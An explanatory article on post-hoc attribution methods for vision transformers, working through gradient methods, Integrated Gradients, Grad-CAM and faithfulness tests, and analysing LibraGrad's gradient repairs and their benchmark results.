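# Post-hoc attribution methods for vision transformers and their faithfulness to the model

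## Vision transformers, attribution maps and the meaning of faithfulness

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. An attribution map gives each pixel, patch or region of an image a score for how much it contributed to one output of a model, usually the output for a single class. The map looks like a heatmap when laid over the image. A post-hoc attribution method computes such a map for a trained model without changing how the model computes its output.

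Engineers use these maps to find mistakes that accuracy figures don't reveal. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of their doctor photographs and women in 93% of their nurse photographs. After they added photographs of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

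A map can help in this way only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model's output depends on. Most familiar methods were developed when convolutional networks dominated computer vision, and the gradient-based ones tend to do worse on transformers. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) still describes stable, high-resolution attribution for vision transformers as an open problem.

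### One image through a ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, in several sizes. ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with 16×16-pixel patches, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Much of the research on attribution uses this model or a closely related one in its experiments.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three channels, so it contains 150,528 numbers. The model cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2 = 224 \cdot 224/16^2 = 196$ patches in a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch holds $16 \cdot 16 \cdot 3 = 768$ numbers, which a learned linear map $E$ turns into a vector of length $D = 768$, called the patch token. (The two lengths match by coincidence, since ViT-Large turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers.) The model carries one token for each patch through all its layers.

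Nothing in the layers that follow depends on the order of the tokens, so the model adds a learned position vector to each one. When training begins, these vectors contain no information about where a patch sits in the image. By the end of training, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, and the rows and columns of the grid showed up in the similarities. The model also places one extra learned vector at the front of the sequence. This is the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and gathers information from the patch tokens along the way. So 197 vectors enter the first layer:

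$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Each layer $\ell$ then updates the whole sequence in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN stands for LayerNorm, which works on one token at a time. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's 768 entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, giving $(x_i - \mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then applies a learned scale and shift. The last term in each equation is a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its result.

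MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only place where tokens exchange information. Three learned linear maps turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key measures how well the two match. Softmax, which exponentiates the matches and divides by their sum, converts each row of them into positive weights that add up to one. The output for token $i$ is the average of all the values under those weights:

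$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{SA}(z) = AV$$

ViT-B/16 runs twelve such operations, or heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head works with vectors of length $D_h = 64$, and a final linear map combines their outputs. Each head produces a 197 by 197 matrix $A$, so a single image yields 144 attention matrices across the twelve layers. In each matrix, the class token's row contains one weight per patch and so has the form of an attribution map, but this does not establish that the weights measure how much each patch contributes to the prediction.

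The MLP, a two-layer network, processes each token separately. It expands the token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies the non-linear function GELU, and reduces the result back to 768. GELU multiplies each number $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, so large positive numbers stay almost unchanged and large negative ones become nearly zero.

After the twelfth layer, the model applies LayerNorm once more and feeds only the class token to a linear classifier. For ImageNet, the standard dataset of labelled photographs, the classifier returns 1,000 numbers called logits, one per class, and a softmax converts these into probabilities. An attribution map explains a single number, the target score, which is normally the logit or probability of one class. Because the model discards the patch tokens from the last layer, a patch can affect the output only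 through what attention has already moved into the class token. Some transformers have no class token, so methods that depend on one cannot run on them.

Convolutional networks handle space differently. A convolution slides a small filter across the image, so each output depends on a small neighbourhood, and shifting the image shifts the output with it. The intermediate results keep the spatial layout of the image from layer to layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only the MLP layers in a ViT are local in this sense, while self-attention spans the whole image. They measured how far across the image each head gathers information and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of it, while others covered only short distances. The two kinds of network also differ in their arithmetic. A classical convolutional network uses the ReLU function, which sets negative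 numbers to zero and keeps positive ones unchanged, so the whole network behaves like a linear function in a small region around almost any image. Softmax, GELU and the division in LayerNorm break this property, and Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace the poorer gradient maps on transformers to these operations.

### The basic gradient methods

Let $x$ be the image as a list of numbers and $f(x)$ the target score. The plain gradient map is

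$$M(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

and each entry measures how fast the score would change if one pixel value changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network delivers all 150,528 entries. Their signs are awkward to read. A white ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a white one can support the same class with gradients of opposite sign, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observe, and for ImageNet photographs they got clearer pictures from absolute values.

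A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen with an image classifier that is already certain of its answer.

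Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient entry by the pixel value itself:

$$\text{IxG}(x) = x \odot \nabla f(x)$$

where $\odot$ means entry by entry. The reasoning comes from linear models. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, then the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what input $i$ adds to the total. The multiplication has a side effect, however: any pixel with the value zero gets no attribution, whatever its role. Smilkov and colleagues mention a black ball on a white background, which could never light up if zero encodes black. Standard ImageNet preprocessing subtracts the average colour first, and there the pixels that vanish are a dull mid-tone. In the example of the flat function, Input×Gradient gives $2 \cdot 0 = 0$ and is no improvement.

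Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does repair that case. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, commonly all black, moves in a straight line to the real image, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the flat function with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calls per image, and Mehri and colleagues use 50.

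The attributions from Integrated Gradients always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the target score for the image $x$ minus the score for the baseline image $x'$. For later methods, completeness means that all attributions, including those for the network's constant bias terms, sum to the target score itself. Integrated Gradients comes close to this when the baseline score is close to zero. Completeness is a fairly weak condition because it constrains only the sum, so a map that assigned the entire score to one corner pixel would satisfy it.

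Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the claim firmer support with four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a certain class of methods. Users still have to choose the baseline.

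SmoothGrad deals with noise. Smilkov and colleagues followed the gradient of one pixel along a path of images so short that a person could not tell the first from the last, and saw it fluctuate sharply although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image $n$ times and average the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

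Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 samples made little further difference. The researchers judged the maps by eye, looking through 200 random images on a convolutional network, Inception v3, and preferred those whose highlights stayed on the object. They concede that the noise in the original maps might accurately describe what the network does.

The last of the basic methods, Grad-CAM, gives up pixel detail. Selvaraju and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small image-shaped grids $A^k$, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of a feature map to obtain one weight for that map. It then adds up the feature maps under these weights and keeps the positive part:

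$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse map (14 by 14 for the VGG network in their experiments) that software then enlarges to the size of the photograph.

Grad-CAM can be applied to a ViT-B/16 by putting the patch tokens back into their 14 by 14 grid and treating each of their 768 entries as a feature map. This fails at the final output, where the gradient for every patch token is zero because only the class token reaches the classifier, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) explains. That paper instead uses the class token's row in the last attention layer as the feature map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the patch tokens at the normalisation at the start of the last layer. Both methods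 are called Grad-CAM, but their scores are not interchangeable.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) shows why a good-looking attribution map can be unfaithful to the model. The researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

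One attribution map for that husky might highlight the dog's muzzle and ears, while another highlights the snow and leaves the dog blank. Most people would find the first more convincing, but the second describes the classifier correctly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper is about language models, but its distinctions also apply to images. An attribution map for an image is faithful if its scores reflect what the model's output depends on. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter requirement that higher scores correspond to greater influence on the prediction, and larger gaps between scores to larger gaps in influence.

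In the husky experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow as something it might rely on. After they saw explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. A faithful explanation was useful here because it contradicted what a viewer would expect. A map highlighting the dog's face would have given the students more reason to trust a classifier they should not have trusted. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious case, in which a judge reads a prediction of reoffending along with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the model reached its prediction.

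Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement or labels from human annotators. People who could tell by eye whether a map is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either, because an explanation can lead them to right answers without describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of image. Heatmaps also rely on the assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. A single score per patch cannot show that two patches matter only in combination.

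Faithfulness can conflict with other goals, such as interpretability, which for a map means how easily a person can read it. A pixel map of the 224 by 224 photograph contains 50,176 scores, and a map that marks three whole regions is much easier to take in. Selvaraju and colleagues saw a direct conflict between the two goals, since a complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. They compared Grad-CAM with a map made by covering patches one at a time and recording the change in score, using 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a sharper-looking variant of the plain gradient. Grad-CAM did better, but its correlation was still low.

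Flexibility is the range of architectures, outputs and region sizes that a method can handle without redesign. A method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs works on nearly anything. Grad-CAM needs gradients and a grid of features, but it handles any differentiable output, such as the words of an image caption. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, needs a class token and attention between all tokens. Nishankar and colleagues could compute it on only one of the eight networks in their benchmark.

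### The standard tests and which way they point

Several common tests compare a map with the position of the labelled object, and higher scores are better in all of them. The pointing game reports the share of maps whose highest point falls on the object, which often means inside a rectangle around it. The energy test reports the fraction of the map's total attribution that lies inside the object's exact outline. Segmentation average precision measures how well the map predicts that outline. Across a range of thresholds, it computes precision, the share of pixels above the threshold that belong to the object, and recall, the share of the object that those pixels cover, then summarizes the resulting curve as one number. It has an advantage over pixel accuracy and intersection over union, which are often reported alongside it, because it doesn't require choosing a single threshold.

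Scores on these tests mean little without the score of a random map for comparison. In the 1,000 images that Nishankar and colleagues used, the rectangle around the object filled 59% of the picture on average, and random points scored 0.61 in the pointing game. Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 scored 0.93. In the energy test, the random level was 0.18 and Grad-CAM scored 0.56 on the same model.

All of these measure localisation, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the model relies on the object. The faithful map of the husky would score badly on all of them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) make the same point in *RISE* with a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly by the road, a map that shows this will score worse when tested against the car's outline.

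They proposed two tests that don't use the object's position. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map ranks most important, and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. With a good map, the probability drops sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. The probability should rise early, so a larger area is better. Deletion tests for necessary evidence, the parts whose removal lowers the score, and insertion tests for sufficient evidence, the parts that keep the score up when the rest is missing. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives a combined measure, for which higher is better.

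Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check the order of removal. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* uses two versions of deletion, and both track the model's accuracy over many images while between 10% and 90% of the pixels disappear. "Positive perturbation" removes the most relevant pixels first, and lower is better. "Negative perturbation" removes the least relevant first, and higher is better, because accuracy should survive the loss of irrelevant pixels. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, follows the same convention. Other papers reverse the direction of the score or give a familiar name to a different order:

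| Source | Name of the test | Order | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | Deletion | Removes most important first | Lower |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | Insertion | Restores most important first | Higher |
| *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* | Positive perturbation | Removes most important first | Lower |
| *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* | Negative perturbation | Removes least important first | Higher |
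| Wu and colleagues | Area over the perturbation curve | Removes most important first | Higher |
| Wu and colleagues | Comprehensiveness | Removes least important first | Lower |
| Mehri and colleagues | Most-influential-first deletion | Removes most important first | Higher |

The last row is easy to misread because Mehri and colleagues report how far performance degrades, so higher scores are better. A random map scores 26.5 on ImageNet and their best method scores 63.9. The term "comprehensiveness" is even more confusing, since Jacovi and Goldberg use it for the effect of removing the highest-ranking features, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues mean by it.

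The gap between the scores for the two orders is often more informative than either score alone. A random map should score about the same both ways, because both orders are then random. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Grad-CAM on a ViT-Base model scored 34.06 in positive perturbation and 41.52 in negative, a gap of about 7 points. The paper's own method scored 17.03 and 54.16, a gap of about 37 points.

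Methods can also rank differently under the two removal orders. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports an average gain of 3.97 points over its baseline when the least relevant parts are removed first, but a small loss in half the cases when the most relevant are removed first. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) gives an example of how this happens. In a picture where the target class is another animal, its method gives a zebra negative scores, while an older method gives it a small positive score. When the most relevant tokens are removed first, the two methods perform similarly because both rank the target animal highest. When the least relevant are removed first, the newer method performs clearly better because its scores cause the zebra to be removed at once, which helps the target class.

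## Why gradients misstate what a transformer's inputs contribute

Mehri and colleagues trace the poor gradient maps on transformers to softmax, GELU and LayerNorm. They argue that the contributions in a faithful map must add up to the whole target score. Gradients meet this condition on a classical convolutional network once the bias terms are included, but not on a transformer, where a few operations in each layer double some contributions and cancel others. Their method, LibraGrad, corrects the gradients of those operations without changing the model's output. The algebra holds up, and the correction raises evaluation scores almost everywhere they tried it. Their argument is weakest where it links this sum to faithfulness, since attributions can add up to the target score and still be wrong about which patch mattered.

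### When attributions add up to the score

Input×Gradient is exact for a linear model, but most layers also add a constant. If $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, multiplying the inputs by their gradients recovers $w \cdot x$ and misses $b$. The remedy is to treat each bias as one more input with its own gradient. A function is FullGrad-complete if the products then sum to the output for every input:

$$\sum_j x_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k} = f(x)$$

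The first sum runs over the inputs $x_j$ and the second over the network's biases $b_k$.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) showed why ReLU networks satisfy this condition. If such a network has no biases, multiplying its input by any positive $k$ multiplies its output by $k$, so $f(kx) = k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives $\nabla f(x) \cdot x = f(x)$. The same argument covers networks with biases if the biases are treated as extra inputs that scale with the image.

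The flat function from the previous section, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, shows that biases can account for output that Input×Gradient does not attribute to the input. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, but Input×Gradient assigns 0 to the input. The function has two biases, both equal to 1. The gradient is 1 for the outer bias and 0 for the inner one, so multiplying each bias by its gradient gives attributions of 1 and 0. Together with the input's 0, these sum to the output. Integrated Gradients also gives a total of 1, but assigns all of it to the input.

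Mehri and colleagues extend the result to every locally affine function, meaning one that equals $Wx + b$ in a small region around the input. They prove that chaining or adding such functions gives another locally affine function. The result therefore covers convolutions, average pooling, ReLU, residual connections and batch normalisation, which at test time divides by a standard deviation stored during training. LayerNorm computes its standard deviation from the current token, so the sum no longer holds.

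### Products count twice and LayerNorm cancels

For $f(x) = x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$, the output is 9 and the gradient is $2x = 6$, so Input×Gradient gives $3 \cdot 6 = 18$. The product rule differentiates each factor in turn while holding the other fixed, and each of the two resulting terms, multiplied by the input, gives the full output of 9. Mehri and colleagues prove that the attributions for a product of any two complete functions (those whose attributions sum to their output) sum to twice the product.

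Gradients can misrank patches when they scale the contributions of parallel paths by different factors. If they doubled every contribution, the ranking would not change. Mehri and colleagues use $f(a, c) = a^2 + c$ as their example. With $a = 3$ and $c = 9$, both terms contribute 9 to an output of 18, but Input×Gradient assigns 18 to $a$ and 9 to $c$. Every layer of a transformer has this form, because the residual connection adds the layer's unchanged input to what the layer computed.

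Division has the opposite effect. For $f(a, b) = a/b$ with $a = 6$ and $b = 2$, the output is 3. The attribution for $a$ is $6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 3$, and for $b$ it is $2 \cdot (-\tfrac{6}{4}) = -3$, so they sum to 0.

LayerNorm contains a division of this kind. Suppose a token had only four entries, (1, 7, 9, 15). Their mean is 8 and their standard deviation is 5, so LayerNorm returns (−1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4). Doubling the entries to (2, 14, 18, 30) doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, and the result is the same four numbers. Multiplying an input by its gradient and adding up the products measures how fast the output changes as the whole input grows in proportion. Here it hardly changes at all, so the total has to be close to zero. For the last output, 1.4, the four attributions are 0.048, −0.252, −0.576 and 0.780, which sum to zero. (The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator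 keeps the total from being exactly zero.)

In the last layer of a ViT-B/16, a patch can affect the output only through attention, which reads each patch token after LayerNorm. If someone computes Input×Gradient at the input of that layer and adds up the 768 entries of each token, the entries nearly cancel and every patch gets a score near zero. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, is equivalent to Input×Gradient on the last layer. In experiments by Mehri and colleagues, it scored 25.7 in deletion on ViT-L, below the 29.5 of a random map. The cancellation is a plausible cause, but it can't be equally severe in every model, because HiResCAM scored 59.1 on another transformer, EVA2-S.

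GELU computes $x \cdot \Phi(x)$, where both factors depend on $x$. At $x = 1$ the output is about 0.84, but Input×Gradient gives 1.08. The error shrinks for large positive or negative $x$, where $\Phi(x)$ levels off near 1 or 0.

Attention multiplies weights by values, and the model computes both from the tokens. The gradient therefore flows back to the tokens through the values and through the queries and keys that set the weights. The route through the values already accounts for the output. The route through the queries and keys, which passes through the softmax, adds an extra amount whose size and sign vary from image to image.

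### The repair, operation by operation

LibraGrad corrects gradients in two ways. It can hold a quantity constant in the backward pass, so that its value still enters the calculation but no gradient flows through it. It can also scale the gradients of two branches so that their shares add up to one. Either method corrects the attribution for $x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$. Holding one factor constant or halving the ordinary gradient of 6 gives a gradient of 3, and so an attribution of 9.

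| Operation | Ordinary gradient | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, $\text{softmax}(QK^\top)V$ | Flows through weights and values | Holds the weights constant |
| GELU, $x \cdot \Phi(x)$ | Flows through $x$ and the gate $\Phi(x)$ | Holds the gate constant |
| LayerNorm, $(x-\mu)/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$ | Flows through numerator and denominator | Holds the denominator constant |
| Self-gating, two branches multiplied | Flows through both branches in full | Halves the gradient of each branch |

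ViT-B/16 does not use self-gating, but some newer transformers use it in place of the ordinary MLP. Halving works only if both branches are complete. Mehri and colleagues do not use it for attention because the softmax weights are not a complete function of the tokens. Instead, they cut the route through the weights and rely on the values alone.

In the LayerNorm example, the repaired attributions for the last output are −0.05, −0.35, −0.45 and 2.25. They sum to 1.4, as they should. The mean needs no repair because it is a linear function of the entries.

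The repaired network is linear apart from its biases, and its output on this image exactly matches the real network's. A standard linear approximation built from the ordinary gradient also matches, but only after adding a leftover constant. Srinivas and Fleuret call such constants implicit biases and point out that, for any function, counting them makes the contributions sum to the output. The constants must then be assigned to pixels, a problem LibraGrad avoids by never creating them.

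Two operations at the end of some models keep their ordinary gradients: the softmax that converts logits into probabilities, and the rescaling of image vectors to a fixed length in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. No other route runs parallel to them, so they can't distort the balance between routes. Mehri and colleagues tried several complete replacements for these gradients and found no meaningful improvement.

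Like the ordinary gradient, the repair needs only one forward and one backward pass. It also requires little engineering, because automatic differentiation software has a built-in command for holding a value constant, and any module without a special rule uses its ordinary gradient. Relevance propagation uses closely related rules but needs a new one for each new module.

Researchers studying the internal mechanisms of language models already used part of this technique. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats LayerNorm's standard deviation as a constant and describes this as common practice. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adopts LibraGrad for vision transformers and also attributes the output to features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a token into many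 rarely active components. Because the autoencoder has its own normalisation step, the method has to block the gradient there as well to keep the sum intact.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) accepts the diagnosis but proposes a different fix. It multiplies each layer's gradient by a single number to give all layers gradients of the same overall size. This can stop one layer from dominating the others, but it can't restore the sum within a layer, because a LayerNorm total near zero stays near zero after the multiplication.

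### Scores before and after the repair

Mehri and colleagues tested the repair on seven vision transformers and one attention-free network, all trained on ImageNet. They ran the deletion test on 1,000 random images per dataset, removing the most important patches first and dropping them from the token sequence where the model allowed it. They tracked how often the model kept its original prediction as patches were removed, then subtracted the area under that curve from 100, so higher is better. They measured segmentation average precision on 5,000 images with object outlines.

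They applied the repair to eight methods. FullGrad+ sums Input×Gradient at the input of every layer, plus the bias terms. GradCAM+ and XGradCAM+ are versions of Grad-CAM that also combine layers. AttCAT, GenAtt and TokenTM mix gradients with attention weights. The table gives averages over the seven transformers, or over six for GenAtt and TokenTM, which could not run on SigLIP-L because it has no class token.

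| Method | Deletion, before | Deletion, after | Segmentation, before | Segmentation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 25.4 | – | 38.3 | – |
| Input×Gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 | 48.5 | 65.1 |
| GradCAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| XGradCAM+ | 41.3 | 57.9 | 47.0 | 65.0 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |
| AttCAT | 43.4 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 62.4 |
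| GenAtt | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| TokenTM | 49.8 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 62.2 |

Methods designed for transformers score best before the repair, but FullGrad+, a general-purpose method, scores best on both measures after it. GenAtt and TokenTM gain little in deletion. When the least important patches are removed first, FullGrad+ rises from 81.0 to 86.4, compared with 74.5 for a random map, so the improvement does not depend on one removal order. It also appears on all four sizes of ViT and on three further datasets, including X-rays. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images made to test attribution methods, six of seven scores rise and the seventh stays at 99.7.

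All of these comparisons are among methods that use the model's internals. Mehri and colleagues left out methods that only cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes, because such methods come close to optimising the deletion test directly. The concern is reasonable, but the results are therefore not evidence that FullGrad+ outperforms those methods.

#### Which repairs matter

On EVA2-S, which uses self-gating, the researchers left out individual repairs from FullGrad+:

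| Repairs in place | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| All except GELU-type gates | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| All, but without bias terms | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| All except self-gating | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| All except attention | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| All except attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| All except LayerNorm | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| None | 48.0 | 51.5 |

In theory, GELU-type gates prevent the input contributions from adding up to the model's output, but in practice the gates and biases make almost no difference. LayerNorm matters most. Omitting only its correction returns the deletion score almost to that of the uncorrected method. Oddly, omitting the attention correction as well gives a better score. Adding the attention correction raises the score by 6.5 points if LayerNorm is already corrected, but lowers it by 11.3 points if it isn't.

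So the effects of the repairs don't simply add up, and an incomplete set of repairs can do worse than a smaller set. Anyone who implements LibraGrad on a new architecture and overlooks a normalisation layer could lose most of the benefit. Mehri and colleagues do not explain the interaction. It does not appear in segmentation precision, where each further omission lowers the score, and the ablation covers only this one model.

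#### A network without attention

MLP-Mixer also cuts an image into patches, but it passes information between them with small fully connected networks instead of attention. It keeps LayerNorm and GELU. The repair raised FullGrad+'s deletion score on MLP-Mixer from 60.2 to 73.1, and Input×Gradient's from 54.5 to 77.0. A random map scored 42.0. Attention therefore can't be the only cause of poor gradient maps.

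Mehri and colleagues go further and conclude that the core issue is unbalanced gradients, not attention mechanisms. Their ablation doesn't support such a sharp contrast, because the attention repair improved the score by 6.5 points on EVA2-S. They also didn't test a convolutional network. If their account is right, gradient maps should also suffer in a modern one with LayerNorm and GELU, so that would have been the natural test.

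#### How universal is the improvement?

The paper's tables compare scores with and without the repair across seven transformers, with 54 pairs for each measure. The repair improves deletion in 53 pairs and segmentation precision in 51, so the attributions are not "universally better", as the paper's title describes them.

The largest drop is in segmentation, where GradCAM+ falls from 60.3 to 46.7 on DeiT3-H. It also falls from 44.3 to 41.7 on SigLIP-L. Its deletion score rises on both models, from 44.5 to 48.7 on DeiT3-H. The maps match the labelled object less closely but are better at finding the patches the model needed, so the drops are stronger evidence against the claim that the repair improves every metric than against its faithfulness.

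TokenTM on BEiT2-L is a clearer failure because it gets worse on both measures, from 39.6 to 38.3 in deletion and from 56.0 to 54.2 in segmentation. On the X-ray dataset, Input×Gradient drops from 25.5 to 21.6 in deletion, where a random map scores 15.1. Scores almost always improve, however, and FullGrad+ improves on all seven transformers in the main deletion and segmentation results.

### Why Integrated Gradients does not solve the problem

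The attributions from Integrated Gradients have a guaranteed total only when the integral is exact. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, so the guarantee does not by itself make the repair unnecessary.

That sum fails for LayerNorm. As the four entries (1, 7, 9, 15) shrink towards zero along the straight path to an all-zero baseline, LayerNorm returns the same four numbers almost all the way. Its output falls to zero only at the end, where the entries are so small that $\varepsilon$ is no longer negligible. If $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, this happens when the entries have shrunk to roughly 0.0002 of their original size. A sum with 50 equal steps takes its sample nearest the baseline at 0.02, a hundred times that size, and misses the entire change. Mehri and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of steps the approximation tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

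Their proof concerns a LayerNorm that receives its input directly. In a complete ViT, position vectors and biases keep the tokens away from zero even when the image is blank, so the failure may be only partial, but it is still large in practice. On 100 images, the attributions from 50 steps missed the required total by an average of 6.2 logits, while repaired FullGrad missed its total by 0.0.

In deletion tests, Integrated Gradients averages 32.1, barely above the 30.7 of plain Input×Gradient. Mehri and colleagues also integrated the other methods along the same path. On ViT-L, this lowered FullGrad+'s score from 45.1 to 42.1, while LibraGrad raised it to 62.4. Integrated Gradients did slightly better than the repaired Input×Gradient in one comparison, scoring 46.3 against 45.9 on ViT-L when accuracy was measured against the true labels instead of the model's original predictions.

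*LIG* (2026) keeps the integration but shortens the path by applying Integrated Gradients separately to a transformer's attention and MLP modules. This preserves the sum of the attributions at each module's boundary. The method then requires a baseline for every module, and the choice of baseline affects the results in the experiments.

### Completeness does not decide who gets the credit

For an image with two patches and a target score of 1, the attributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both complete, though they rank the patches in opposite order. Changing the gradients to restore completeness leaves the same ambiguity. For $f(a, b) = a \cdot b$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, halving the gradients gives 5 to each input. Holding $a$ constant gives 0 to $a$ and 10 to $b$, and holding $b$ constant does the reverse. All three results are complete, so the choice between them needs another justification.

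It is doubtful that ranking patches requires completeness, which Mehri and colleagues call necessary for faithfulness. They tested a bias-free version of DecompX, a method that tracks each patch's share of every token through the layers. The sum of its attributions missed the target score by 199.1 on average, against 6.2 for Integrated Gradients, but it ranked patches better, scoring 42.0 in deletion against 32.1.

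FullGrad+, the best method in the comparison, isn't complete either. Repaired FullGrad sums to the target score, but FullGrad+ adds up Input×Gradient from every layer. In a twelve-layer network without biases, each layer's attributions would sum to the score, so the final map would sum to twelve times the score. This factor doesn't change the ranking, but it means completeness can't explain why FullGrad+ does better than the other methods.

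Repaired Input×Gradient, which is complete apart from the biases, averages 45.1 in the table. Unrepaired GenAtt, which lacks this property, averages 48.7. Combining layers gives an average of 40.6 without the repair and 64.2 with it.

Similarly, FullGrad's heatmap does not sum to the score, because Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values and rescale each part before adding the parts up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, lists FullGrad as exactly complete, which is true of the full set of terms but not of the heatmap.

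In a network made of linear pieces, one would expect two images in the same piece to get the same importance scores, because the network responds to changes in both in the same way. Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no map with one score per input can in general have this property and be complete, because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, and $D$ scores can't represent them all.

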